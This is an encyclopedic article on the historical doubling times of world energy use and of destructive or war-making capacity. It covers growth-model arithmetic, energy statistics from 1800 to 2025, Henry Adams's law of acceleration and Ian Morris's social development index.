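# Historical growth rates of energy production and destructive capacity, and their doubling times

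## Growth rates, doubling times and what is being measured

Energy production and destructive capacity are two measures of how much a society can do. Energy production covers the energy people use from coal, oil, gas, wood, sunlight and other sources. Destructive capacity is the harm that existing weapons or methods could do if used, rather than the harm they have done. Both have grown enormously since 1800, but unevenly. Growth in energy production sped up until about 1970 and then slowed, while destructive capacity has moved in jumps and has sometimes fallen.

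Writers have compared energy production and destructive capacity for more than a century, partly because both draw on the same science and industry, and partly because an explosion is a release of energy. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He expected the bombs that then threatened officials in Paris to "double in force and number every ten years". In *Human Values and the Technology of Weapons*, a talk of 1972, the physicist Bernard Feld also gave a doubling time of about ten years for most products of modern industry, from lethal weapons to TV dinners. Both men worried that people would not adapt that quickly.

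Doubling times are useful here because they are always measured in units of time, so they can be compared even when the growing quantities have different units. A coal mine and a bomber fleet have no common measure of size, but figures for each at two dates are enough to work out which is growing faster.

### Doubling times and the time to a threshold

If a quantity grows by a fraction r every year, then after t years it is (1 + r)^t times as large. Setting that factor to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

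T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 2% a year, r is 0.02 and T is 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35 years. The doubling time between two historical figures is the number of years between them divided by the number of doublings in the ratio of the later figure to the earlier one. A rise from 10 to 80 over 60 years is three doublings of 20 years each.

Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, estimates doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. This works well for slow growth but badly for very fast growth. At 100% a year, it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years, when the true answer is one year.

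| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Time to grow tenfold (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 | 231 |
| 2% | 35.0 | 116 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 78 |
| 7% | 10.2 | 34 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 16 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The same arithmetic dates the crossing of a threshold, meaning a level at which a rule applies or a danger becomes much greater:

t = T × log₂(threshold / current level)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a threshold and the current level is the number of doublings left before the threshold is reached. Suppose a capability scores 50 today and doubles every three years, and a rule applies once it reaches 800. The threshold is 16 times the current level, which is four doublings, so the rule applies in 12 years. If the danger actually begins at 8,000, the drafters set the threshold ten times too low. A factor of ten is only about 3.3 doublings, so a correct threshold would be reached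 in about 22 years instead of 12.

An error in the doubling time can matter more. If the score doubles every six years instead of every three, the original 12 years become 24, and the wait for every other threshold doubles too. Balbi and Lingam (2024), who use an equivalent formula for a civilisation's energy use in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, also point out that the waiting time varies inversely with the growth rate but only logarithmically with the starting level.

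A rough threshold, however, is good enough for planning only while it is many doublings away. A shift of 3.3 doublings moves the date by ten years for the invented capability and by 116 years for something that grows at 2%. The true threshold may also be lower than the estimate. If the danger begins at 80, it is two years off, and if it begins at 40, it is already here.

The formula for how long a finite resource lasts is slightly different, because the resource runs out when total future use equals the amount remaining. It lasts (1/k) × ln(1 + kR/P) years, where R is the remaining resource, P is current yearly use and k is the growth rate. Bartlett used this formula to calculate that the oil left in the lower 48 states would have lasted 15.6 years if production had grown 7% a year from its 1970 level. Adding Alaskan oil and a generous guess for oil shale more than doubled the resource but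 extended its life only to 24.1 years. An Earth made entirely of oil would last 342 years by the same formula if production grew about 7% a year, as world production had been doing.

A 2026 conference abstract, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, considers what happens if artificial intelligence raises the growth of electricity demand from 3% a year to 15%. As the table above shows, this would cut every waiting time to about a fifth, so a wait of 3,000 years would become about 630. The abstract describes timelines of several millennia collapsing into decades, which would require a much larger reduction.

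### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

The formulas for T and t assume exponential growth, in which r is constant and every doubling takes the same time.

Exponential growth cannot last indefinitely in a finite world. Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing at 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, while the galaxy probably holds fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. The limit for energy is much nearer. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and Balbi and Lingam calculate that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years of the start of that growth.

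In logistic growth, each doubling takes longer than the last as the quantity approaches a ceiling, and once it reaches half the ceiling, it never doubles again. If L is the ceiling and x the current level, the growth rate is its original value multiplied by (1 − x/L). A quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate, so the early part of a logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential one, especially with data as rough as most historical series.

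Platt (1965), in *The Step to Man*, argued that much of modern technology was already on the upper part of such a curve. He was largely right about travel, since airliners still fly at about the 600 miles an hour he quoted. He also thought that computers were nearing a plateau, because signals inside them cannot outrun light, but they have since become faster by many orders of magnitude. A real ceiling can be too far off to affect the next dozen doublings. Feld warned that a system can also overshoot its ceiling if it reacts too slowly, and then fall to a much lower level than it could have sustained.

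In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows how an economy might grow this way. The example economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would alone double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input, tripling it from two to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth accelerates because technology improves along with the other inputs. If technology stood still, output would only grow in proportion to them.

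Doublings that keep shrinking lead to an odd result. Suppose that each one takes half as long as the last. If the first takes T₁, the total time for all of them is

T₁ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2T₁

If each doubling takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number of doublings fit into twice the time of the first. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) discusses this pattern in machines that design their own faster successors. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, speed passes every finite level within four years. The total time is finite whenever each doubling takes the same fraction of the time of the last. If that fraction were 90%, the total would be ten times the length of the first doubling.

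No physical process can follow that series to its end. In the two-year example, the thirtieth doubling would have to take about 0.12 seconds, less time than light takes to circle the Earth. Energy and materials also run out, and Roodman adds that people need time to adopt an innovation, a delay the smooth equations leave out. He interprets an infinity in a model as a sign that something missing from the model has begun to matter.

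The best-known case is a half-joking 1960 calculation by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who extended a hyperbolic curve of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth has halved since peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968. Roodman's curve for the world economy fits twelve thousand years of estimates well and reaches infinity around 2047, but growth since 1990 has been slower than the curve implies.

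A shorter run of accelerating doublings is still possible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI systems have entered such a run on software tasks whose results are easy to check. A system that can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes can work for longer and longer, so past some point each doubling of the task length it can manage is easier than the last.

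The practical test for a historical series is to list its doubling times in order and see whether they hold steady, lengthen or shorten. This test fails where growth comes in jumps. By Platt's figures, the largest bombs became a million times more powerful within about a decade, or twenty doublings averaging six months each. But nearly all of that increase came in two thousandfold steps, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, and nobody could have predicted either from the trend in chemical explosives.

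### Energy, power and units

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which it flows. A ton of oil holds about ten times as much energy as a ton of TNT, but a stove takes weeks to burn the oil. TNT works as a weapon because it releases its energy in a fraction of a millisecond.

| Unit | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Exajoule (EJ) | Energy | 10¹⁸ joules |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | Energy | 0.0036 EJ |
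| Million tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe) | Energy | 0.0419 EJ |
| Ton of TNT | Energy of an explosion | 4.184 × 10⁹ joules |
| Terawatt (TW) | Power | 10¹² joules per second, or 31.5 EJ over a year |

Balbi and Lingam put world primary energy use in 2022 at 180,000 TWh, which equals 648 EJ, or about 15,500 Mtoe. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, this is an average power of 20.5 TW. The year's total also equals the energy of 155 billion tons of TNT, so the world uses as much energy every hour as a large hydrogen bomb releases. A joule in a power station and a joule in a warhead are not comparable as threats, so it makes sense to compare only the growth of energy use and destructive capacity.

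Even for energy alone, the doubling time depends on what one counts. Primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, before conversion losses. Adams counted useful power, which by his count doubled six times between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. He noted that a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much useful power in 1900 as in 1840. After dividing by that efficiency gain, the tonnage of coal rose only 16 to 21 times, so it doubled about every 14 years, while useful power doubled every ten.

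The doubling time also depends on whether energy use is measured in total or per person. If total use grows at 2% a year and population at 1%, total use doubles in about 35 years, but use per person grows at about 1% and takes about 70. Total use is the relevant measure for fuel supplies and waste heat. Use per person better reflects how people live, and long-run histories such as Ian Morris's tend to rely on it.

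Annual energy use is also a flow, while an arsenal is a stock that accumulates. If a factory makes 100 missiles every year, the arsenal holds 100 after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight. Each doubling takes longer than the last, which looks like a slowdown even though annual production is constant. An arsenal can also shrink quickly when governments dismantle weapons, even if they keep the knowledge and the plants to build more.

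### Four meanings of destructive capacity

Writers use "destructive capacity" for at least four different quantities. One is the energy a single weapon releases, or its yield. Another is the size of the whole arsenal, measured by number of weapons or total yield. Economists of war might prefer the harm a given sum of money can buy. For terrorism or accidents, the important quantity is the harm a small group could do with the money, skill and materials it could plausibly obtain.

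The yield of individual weapons could fall while the damage an arsenal could do increased. Platt observed in 1965 that the largest hydrogen bombs were already too large to be efficient, and that planners expected several smaller ones to cause more destruction. The number of missiles can also be a misleading measure. According to Feld, the Soviet Union had about 300 intercontinental missiles in the 1960s and the United States had 1,000 to 1,500, but the larger American force gave no advantage because enough Soviet missiles would always get through to American cities.

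Cost and access are also separate measures. A nuclear weapon may be a cheap way for a state to threaten a city, but most small groups are far from being able to build the reactors or enrichment plants needed to make one. Two governments could scrap half their warheads in the same decade that laboratory methods for making a dangerous virus became cheap and widely known, and the harm a small group could do would still have grown.

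Adams and Feld measured different things. The bombs in Adams's chapter were the kind that an assassin might throw at an official, so his forecast concerned small groups. If those bombs doubled in both force and number every decade, their combined power would quadruple in that time, doubling every five years. Feld's calculation for conventional explosives counted the tonnage that armies had used in three wars. This measures harm done, so it would fall to almost nothing in peacetime even if every arsenal were growing. Neither approach works for a virus or malicious software, which have no yield. The only workable measures for those are what an attack could do, what it would cost and how many people could carry it out.

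## World energy use since 1800

People used about thirty times as much energy in 2000 as in 1800. That is just under five doublings, or one every 41 years on average. The first doubling took about 70 years, and the quickest, in the 1950s and 1960s, took about 16.

*Consommation mondiale energie 1800 2000* (Martin-Amouroux, 2018) combines national statistics with estimates based on population where no statistics existed. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie, a French online reference work, publishes the series in English. The series measures consumption, but it also serves as a record of production because the world produces almost exactly as much energy as it consumes.

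| Year | Coal | Oil | Natural gas | Electricity | Wood and other biomass | Total (Mtoe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 7 | – | – | – | 298 | 305 |
| 1840 | 28 | – | – | – | 403 | 431 |
| 1870 | 131 | 1 | – | – | 476 | 607 |
| 1900 | 480 | 25 | 5 | – | 581 | 1,092 |
| 1910 | 731 | 53 | 11 | 1 | 599 | 1,395 |
| 1950 | 925 | 505 | 153 | 29 | 545 | 2,158 |
| 1970 | 1,387 | 2,237 | 815 | 107 | 643 | 5,189 |
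| 2000 | 2,116 | 3,542 | 2,026 | 465 | 1,096 | 9,242 |

The electricity column covers only sources such as hydroelectric and nuclear power, because power from coal, oil or gas already counts under the fuel.

The encyclopedia gives no doubling times. Those below are calculations from its totals, on the assumption that growth was steady within each decade.

| Rise in world energy use (Mtoe) | Period | Doubling time (years) | Average growth per year |
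|---|---|---|---|
| 305 to 610 | 1800–1870 | 70 | 1.0% |
| 610 to 1,220 | 1870–1904 | 34 | 2.0% |
| 1,220 to 2,440 | 1904–1952 | 48 | 1.4% |
| 2,440 to 4,880 | 1952–1968 | 16 | 4.5% |
| 4,621 to 9,242 | 1967–2000 | 33 | 2.1% |

By 2000 the total had not quite doubled again from its 1968 level, so the last row counts back from 2000 instead.

The doubling time fell, rose, fell again and then rose, so neither an exponential nor a hyperbolic curve fits this sequence. Growth had slowed more by the end than the last row shows. Energy use would have doubled in 16 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, 24 years at the 1970s rate, 41 years at the 1980s rate and 58 years at the 1990s rate.

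### Coal, war and oil

Most of the growth in world energy use between 1800 and 1870 came from wood and other biomass, although coal is the usual explanation for nineteenth-century growth. Biomass added 178 Mtoe over that period and coal added 124 Mtoe. In the first half of the century the biggest change was in North America, where energy use rose fivefold because a fast-growing population of settlers had huge forests for fuel.

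Coal use was already doubling every 16 or 17 years, but it had started at about 2% of the world's energy use. By 1870 its share was over a fifth, so growth at almost the same rate increased the total much faster. Coal supplied 349 of the 485 Mtoe that the world added between 1870 and 1900, and the doubling time for all energy use fell from 70 years to 34.

World energy use then rose by only 1.4% in the 1910s. War and revolution cut it by 11% in Western Europe and by 38% in Russia and Eastern Europe, and growth elsewhere barely offset the loss. Growth was faster in the 1920s but fell to about 1% a year in the Depression years of the 1930s. Western Europe used hardly more energy in 1950 than in 1910. If world energy use had kept growing at its 1900–1910 rate, the doubling that began in 1904 would have ended in about 1932 instead of 1952.

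Oil made the next doubling the fastest on record. Oil use more than quadrupled between 1950 and 1970, supplying 57% of the increase in world energy use. In Western Europe, energy use had stagnated for four decades but grew by 5% a year in the 1960s. In Asia, its growth rate rose from 0.6% a year before the war to 4.4% after it, as Japan rebuilt and China, India and South Korea industrialised.

The oil-exporting countries of OPEC raised prices steeply twice in the 1970s, and most economies then began to rely less on oil (Smil, 2019, *What we need to know about the pace of decarbonization*). World oil use more than doubled in the 1960s but grew by only 4% in total during the 1980s. Growth in energy use slowed most in the rich regions, to only 1.2% a year in North America and 0.9% in Western Europe between 1970 and 2000. Expensive oil can only be part of the explanation, because the old growth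 rates did not return after prices collapsed in 1986. More efficient engines, power stations and heating also held consumption down.

Asia kept the world total from slowing further. Its energy use tripled between 1970 and 2000, which accounts for half of the world's increase.

World energy use grew very slowly in the 1990s mostly because the communist economies collapsed, and energy use in Russia and Eastern Europe fell by 27% in ten years. In the rest of the world it grew by 2.0% a year, slightly faster than in the 1980s. At that rate energy use doubles in 35 years, compared with 58 years at the 1990s rate for the whole world. The lasting change after 1970 was therefore a fall in growth from about 4.5% a year to about 2%.

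### Wood fuel and accounting methods

Most early compilers of energy statistics left out wood because nobody had kept records of it. Yet coal and other commercial fuels made up less than 5% of the world's energy use, excluding food, in the early 1800s, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*. Malanima (2022), in *World Energy Consumption*, counted food for people and fodder for working animals as well as wood. Whether a series includes these traditional sources greatly affects the earlier doubling times but hardly changes the later ones.

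| Period | Doubling time with wood (years) | Doubling time without wood (years) | Doubling time with wood, food and fodder (Malanima, years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1900 | 50 | 15 | 52 |
| 1900–1950 | 51 | 30 | 41 |
| 1950–1970 | 16 | 13 | 17 |
| 1970–2000 | 36 | 36 | 35 |

With wood included, energy use grew about three times as fast during the post-war boom as it did on average in either of the earlier periods in the table. Without wood, it grew only a little faster than in the nineteenth century. Whether growth in energy use "sped up until 1970" therefore depends on counting wood. Counting it seems right for measuring how much energy people used, since a wood fire and a coal fire both heat a room. The column without wood is more relevant to how fast an industry can expand once it has a new fuel.

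The wood figures are also the weakest part of the record. For Asia, which accounted for half of the world's energy use in 1800, Martin-Amouroux multiplied the population by a constant 250 kilograms of oil equivalent per person throughout the nineteenth century. The figure was 300 kilograms for Africa and 650 for Russia and Eastern Europe. Estimated wood use in these regions before 1900 therefore grows only with population, and the series would miss any change in actual consumption per person.

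Another well-known series suggests an even slower start. Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) uses estimates by the energy historian Vaclav Smil for the years before 1965 and modern statistics after that. *Book: Energy and Civilization* (2018), a review of Smil's history of energy, quotes totals of 20 exajoules (EJ) for 1800, of which 98% was wood, and 43 EJ for 1900. Martin-Amouroux's totals are about 13 EJ and 46 EJ, so the two series differ mainly for 1800. Energy use in the nineteenth century doubled about every 91 years by Smil's figures and about every 54 years by Martin-Amouroux's.

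Malanima doubts Smil's early figures because they imply that the average person in 1820 burned more than four kilograms of wood a day, and because Smil does not report his methods or sources. But a series by Victor Court, which Malanima also compares, shows much higher use of wood, food and fodder per person in 1820 than Malanima's own, and a correspondingly slower rise. The first doubling could plausibly have taken 70 to 90 years. A longer first doubling would make the later acceleration look sharper, so the doubt about early wood use does not change the overall pattern.

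Hydroelectric dams burn no fuel, so statisticians have to decide how much primary energy to credit them with. One method counts the heat that the electricity can give off, which is 860 kilocalories per kilowatt-hour. Another counts the fuel that a thermal power station would have burned to generate the same electricity, which is about 2,600 kilocalories per kilowatt-hour. The second method therefore credits the same dam with about three times as much energy. Governments have argued about this for decades. France, with its many nuclear reactors, preferred the larger number, and the United Nations preferred the smaller.

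The Martin-Amouroux series converts electricity at 860 kilocalories per kilowatt-hour. The World Energy Council's total for 2000 is 10,714 Mtoe, 16% higher than the Martin-Amouroux figure, and the Encyclopédie de l'énergie attributes much of the gap to the treatment of electricity. The two series almost agree for 1960, so the average doubling time between 1960 and 2000 is 27 years in the Martin-Amouroux series and 24 in the World Energy Council's. This difference is small compared with the effect of counting wood, but the treatment of electricity matters more as wind and solar power grow.

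### Growth since 2000

Growth in energy use sped up again around 2000. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), a summary by a think tank that helps to produce the review, describes a steep rise between 1996 and 2005, when China was industrialising rapidly and coal became the main source of growth. Growth was still slower than in the 1950s and 1960s. The International Energy Agency's *Key World Energy Statistics* gives world energy supply as 254 EJ in 1973 and 606 EJ in 2019, a doubling time of 37 years.

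World energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025 to just over 600 EJ, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The IEA estimates that demand rose by 1.3%. World energy use would double in about 41 years at the first rate and 54 years at the second.

Part of the gap between the two estimates may come from the extra day in 2024. The Energy Institute adjusts its growth rates for that day, which adds almost 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to its press release *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). The institute also counts commercially traded fuels, while the IEA includes firewood and waste, which helps to explain why the IEA's total had passed 600 EJ six years earlier. Balbi and Lingam's figure for 2022 is higher still, at 648 EJ, probably because it counts wind, solar and hydroelectric power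 by the amount of fuel they replace.

A doubling time calculated from a single year's growth is a poor guide to the coming decades. The IEA put growth in world energy use at 2% in 2024, which implies a doubling time of 35 years, but growth in 2025 implies 54 years. The agency attributes the change to slightly slower economic growth, milder weather that reduced the need for air conditioning, and faster gains in efficiency. In India, an early, strong monsoon brought growth down to about 1%.

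An average over a longer period is steadier but mixes different eras. According to the Energy Institute, energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, which means it doubled every 29 years on average. That period includes the oil boom, and growth has been slower than the average for most of the time since the boom.

### Electricity and solar power

Electricity has grown much faster than energy as a whole. World generation rose from 66.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 1900 to 29,165 TWh in 2022, according to Visualizing Energy's *World electricity generation since 1900*. That is almost nine doublings, averaging 14 years each. Growth in electricity has slowed too. Demand grew by 3% in 2025, a doubling time of 23 years. Most of the growth comes from industry, household appliances and buildings. Data centres use about 2% of the world's electricity.

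The rise of electricity added less to total energy use than one might expect from these numbers, because most electricity is generated from fuels already counted in the total. A factory that replaces its steam engine with power from a coal-fired station still depends on coal, though it may need less of it.

Solar power is growing far faster. Output rose by 30% in 2025, which would double it in 2.6 years, and the IEA's figures show that this is not a single lucky year: the 2025 output of nearly 2,700 TWh was more than twice that of 2022. Yet total energy supply grew by only 1.7%. The reason is that a total grows at the weighted average of the growth rates of its parts:

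growth of total = (share of part 1 × growth of part 1) + (share of part 2 × growth of part 2) + …

In 2024 solar panels produced about 2,100 TWh (7.6 EJ), or 1.3% of world energy supply. At that share, 30% growth in solar output raises the world total by 0.4%. The remaining 98.7% of supply grew by about 1.3%, contributing the other 1.3 percentage points of total growth.

Coal was in much the same position in 1800, when it supplied about 2% of the world's energy. Its use doubled every 16 or 17 years, yet coal, with a little oil and gas, took a century to overtake wood. Solar power is doubling about six times as fast. If it kept growing by 30% a year, it would match today's entire energy supply in about 16 years. That would take six more doublings at the same rate, despite shortages of grid connections and storage that the Energy Institute's partners already describe as holding back the benefits.

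Even then, solar power might not make the total double quickly, because much of it replaces other energy instead of adding to it. In 2025 low-carbon sources met all of the growth in electricity demand, and generation from coal fell slightly. A coal-fired station burns fuel containing roughly three units of energy to produce one unit of electricity. If a solar farm replaces that electricity, its output counts as one unit under the current method, so the world's primary energy supply falls by about two units even though electricity production is unchanged.

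In *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*, Evans and Nam (2026) criticise primary energy as a measure because about two-thirds of it escapes as waste heat. Until 2024, the Energy Institute's review counted wind and solar power by the fuel they saved. The 600 TWh that solar power added in 2025 is 2.2 EJ as electricity, but about 6.5 EJ if counted as the fuel that a thermal station would have burned at 2,600 kilocalories per kilowatt-hour. As more of the economy runs on electricity, primary energy could stay flat while useful energy keeps growing.

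Researchers disagree about how soon any of this will show up in the total. Smil argued in 2019 that the move away from fossil fuels would be slow, as every earlier change of fuel had been. The record at the time supported him. Excluding firewood, fossil fuels' share of the world's energy fell only from 91.3% in 1990 to 90.4% in 2017, despite decades of concern about the climate. Ritchie (2021), in *How have the world's energy sources changed over the last two centuries?*, agrees that past changes were slow but says future ones don't have to be. Coal's share of Britain's electricity, for example, fell from almost two-thirds in 1990 to about 1% thirty years later.

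The fossil share has since fallen to 86.2%, by roughly the same accounting. It fell about four percentage points in eight years, after falling less than one point in the previous 27. However, every fossil fuel also reached a record high in 2025.

### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

Adams believed he had found a general law behind this kind of growth. In *A Law of Acceleration*, he used world coal output as a measure of social progress and based the law on his estimate that the useful power from coal had doubled every ten years.

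Coal data support the estimate well. World coal use rose from 28 Mtoe in 1840 to 480 Mtoe in 1900, a factor of 17, or a doubling every 14.6 years. With the three- or fourfold gain in efficiency that Adams allowed for, the useful energy from coal rose by a factor of 51 to 69, doubling every 9.8 to 10.6 years. Coal use grew steadily, with a doubling time of 12 to 17 years in each of the six decades.

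Other sources give slightly slower growth. Malanima's figures for coal rise from 45 to 529 Mtoe over the same sixty years, a doubling every 17 years, or every 11 to 12 counting the gain in efficiency. Most of the difference comes from the 1840 figure, and the Encyclopédie de l'énergie reports gaps in its coal data for the 1830s and 1840s. Smil's *Energy and Civilization* (2017) gives a hundredfold increase in coal mining between 1810 and 1910, a doubling every 15 years. Adams's growth rate for coal was therefore about right, though perhaps a little high.

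Total energy use, however, had a doubling time of about 45 years between 1840 and 1900, because most people still burned wood. Adams had measured the fastest-growing part of the energy supply and treated it as the measure of society as a whole.

His other evidence was weaker. He noted that in 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower. Halving this every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, "which was accuracy enough for his purposes". He cited no actual ship of 1835, so he assumed the ten-year rule instead of testing it. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, and said that the exact period mattered little once the reader accepted that there was an acceleration. He called it a law of *acceleration* because he claimed that doubling times were getting shorter, and that claim rested on those guesses.

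Adams expected the trend to continue. He mocked the economists of his youth who had predicted a stationary state, and took the discovery of radium as proof that energy was inexhaustible. He wrote that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. He considered that the human mind might reach "its limits of growth", as a vegetable does, but did not apply the idea to coal.

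Coal stopped following Adams's rule within about ten years of his writing. After 1900, coal use did not double again until about 1951. Ten-year doublings would have multiplied the power from coal by about a thousand over the twentieth century, but coal use rose only 4.4-fold and all energy use 8.5-fold. Smil gives a 14-fold increase for all fossil fuels together. Greater efficiency could not have made up the difference, since engines would have had to become about 70 times as efficient, and the better steam engines of 1900 already turned more than a tenth of the energy in their coal into work. Oil kept to Adams's pace between 1950 and 1970, doubling about every nine years, but then slowed as well.

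Adams's forecast failed even though he had sixty years of data showing steady growth in coal, the best-documented fuel of the time, and extrapolated from them about as carefully as anyone could have. He could not have predicted a world war or the switch to oil from the coal figures alone.

Henry Adams had no data for bombs. He applied coal's ten-year doubling time to them, but explosives later developed very differently. He also applied it to the complexity of science, which he thought the average mind had been unable to follow since 1850.

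Adams wrote that if the acceleration lasted one more generation, "it would require a new social mind". He was not certain that people would fail to adapt, because they had adapted for thousands of years, but this time the mind "would need to jump". The case for such a jump depends on which growth rate people experience. Between 1840 and 1900 world energy use grew only two and a half times, while the power from coal grew at least fiftyfold. The larger figure is probably closer to what Adams had lived through, because steam engines and railways demanded far more adjustment than firewood did. But coal did not keep growing at that rate for another generation.

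## Ian Morris's index of energy capture and war-making capacity

Henry Adams had figures for coal but none for weapons. Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, has estimated both energy use and military power for the leading societies of the past 16,000 years. He published the estimates and his reasons for them in *Social Development* (Morris, 2010). By his scores, energy use per person in the West doubled about every 76 years in the twentieth century, and military power doubled about every 18 years. The recent energy figures are based on good statistics, but the military scores are mostly informed guesses.

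### How the index works

Morris created his index to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. It measures what he calls social development, a society's ability to get things done, using four traits: energy capture, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. For each trait, the society that led the world in 2000 gets 250 points, and all others, past and present, get points in proportion. The United States led in energy capture with 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, so one point is worth 920 kilocalories. Morris measures organisation by the population of a society's largest city, and Tokyo was the largest in 2000.

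Morris uses "the West" to mean the societies that descend from the first farmers of south-west Asia, and "the East" to mean those that descend from the first farmers of China's Yellow and Yangzi valleys. He scores only the most developed part of each at each date, so the Western series moves from Mesopotamia and Egypt to Rome, and much later from north-western Europe to the United States.

Energy capture covers food, fuel and raw materials, including the feed that animals eat. An adult needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, but a diet rich in meat counts as about 10,000, because an animal eats roughly ten calories for each one it provides. The simplest tropical hunter-gatherer societies capture 4,000 to 5,000 kilocalories per person a day in total.

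| Year | Energy capture, West (kcal per person per day) | War-making capacity, West (points) | Energy capture, East (kcal per person per day) | War-making capacity, East (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 0.12 | 27,000 | 0.08 |
| 600 | 26,000 | 0.04 | 27,000 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 27,000 | 0.13 | 30,000 | 0.10 |
| 1700 | 32,000 | 0.35 | 33,000 | 0.15 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 0.50 | 36,000 | 0.12 |
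| 1900 | 92,000 | 5.00 | 49,000 | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 250.00 | 104,000 | 12.50 |

### Doubling times in the West

Western energy capture doubled about every 78 years in the nineteenth century and every 76 in the twentieth. War-making capacity doubled about every 30 years in the nineteenth century and every 18 in the twentieth. Both grew much more slowly between 1500 and 1800, when war-making capacity took about 150 years to double and energy capture rose by only 41% over the whole period.

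Over the 16,000 years, the doubling time of energy capture became far shorter, but not steadily. The rise from 4,000 to 8,000 kilocalories took 9,000 years, and the next doubling took 2,750 years. The third doubling was nearly complete in Roman times, at 31,000 kilocalories, but then energy capture fell, and the West did not reach 32,000 until 1700. If growth was steady within each century, the fourth doubling took about 160 years and the fifth just under 80.

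This series shows almost the same growth rate for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, although world energy use grew much faster in the twentieth. One reason is that Morris measures energy per person, which leaves out population growth. He also gives no figures between 1900 and 2000, so the series averages the post-war boom together with the later slowdown.

War-making capacity, by contrast, is a score for a whole society, and a larger population can support a larger army. This exaggerates the gap between the two doubling times. The population of the United States almost quadrupled during the twentieth century. If its people used about 92,000 kilocalories each a day in 1900, the country's total energy capture rose roughly ninefold over the century, doubling every 31 years. That is still a much smaller increase than the fiftyfold rise in Morris's war-making score.

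### The guess behind the twentieth-century score

Morris defines war-making capacity by the number of fighters a society can field, adjusted for the range and force of their weapons, their speed of deployment, their defences and their supplies. He also tries to allow for morale and leadership. He does not use a formula to combine these factors. For the twentieth century, he compared the forces of 1900 and 2000 item by item and then chose a ratio of 50:1.

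Army size contributes little to that ratio. The largest army of 1900, Russia's, had 1.16 million men, and the largest of 2000, China's, had about 2.25 million on active service. Weapons changed much more. A British Lee-Enfield rifle fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute in 1900, while the American M16 can fire 700 to 950. The best field gun of 1900 could fire 15 shells a minute over 7.5 kilometres. A modern howitzer fires only two to five a minute, but it reaches at least 24 kilometres, and half of its guided shells land within five metres of the target. Military aircraft did not exist in 1900, when battleships could hit targets nearly 23 kilometres away. The aircraft on a modern carrier can strike at more than 700 kilometres.

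Morris cites common estimates that artillery became twenty times as powerful during the twentieth century and anti-tank fire sixty times as powerful after 1918. His ratio of 50:1 is within that range, but he calls it "no more than a guesstimate", considers 100:1 about equally plausible, and mentions 25:1 as a possibility. Later he gives the twentieth-century increase as twentyfold, probably by mistake, since his table has 5 points for 1900 and 250 for 2000.

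| Increase in war-making capacity, 1900–2000 | Western score for 1900 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 12.5 | 23 |
| 25 times | 10 | 22 |
| 50 times | 5 | 18 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 15 |

The nineteenth-century figure is just as uncertain. Morris guesses that war-making capacity rose tenfold but says the true increase could easily have been twentyfold, which would make the doubling time 23 years instead of 30. If capacity rose twentyfold in the nineteenth century and 25-fold in the twentieth, its growth hardly accelerated. The scores are therefore much better evidence that war-making capacity grew fast in both centuries than that its growth sped up.

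A ratio of 50:1 also gives nuclear weapons little weight. By Morris's figures, the US Eighth Air Force dropped the equivalent of 700,000 tons of TNT on Germany in three years, and a single bomb tested by the Soviet Union in 1961 was at least 70 times as powerful. Measured by explosive force alone, the increase since 1900 would be far more than fiftyfold. Morris argues that nuclear weapons can still be compared with other weapons, since tons of TNT can measure both, and that armed forces still rely on rifles, ships and aircraft. His score is closer to a measure of how well a society can fight than of how much it can destroy.

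### Does military power follow energy?

Morris describes war-making capacity as "a function of energy capture" that surges once energy capture reaches about 100,000 kilocalories. He finds similar thresholds for cities, which could reach half a million to a million people only above about 27,000 kilocalories. He argues that small changes at the margin of a society's energy budget make a large difference to what it can organise. If people need 25,000 kilocalories for food, heat and shelter, a 7% rise from 27,000 to 29,000 doubles the energy left for everything else.

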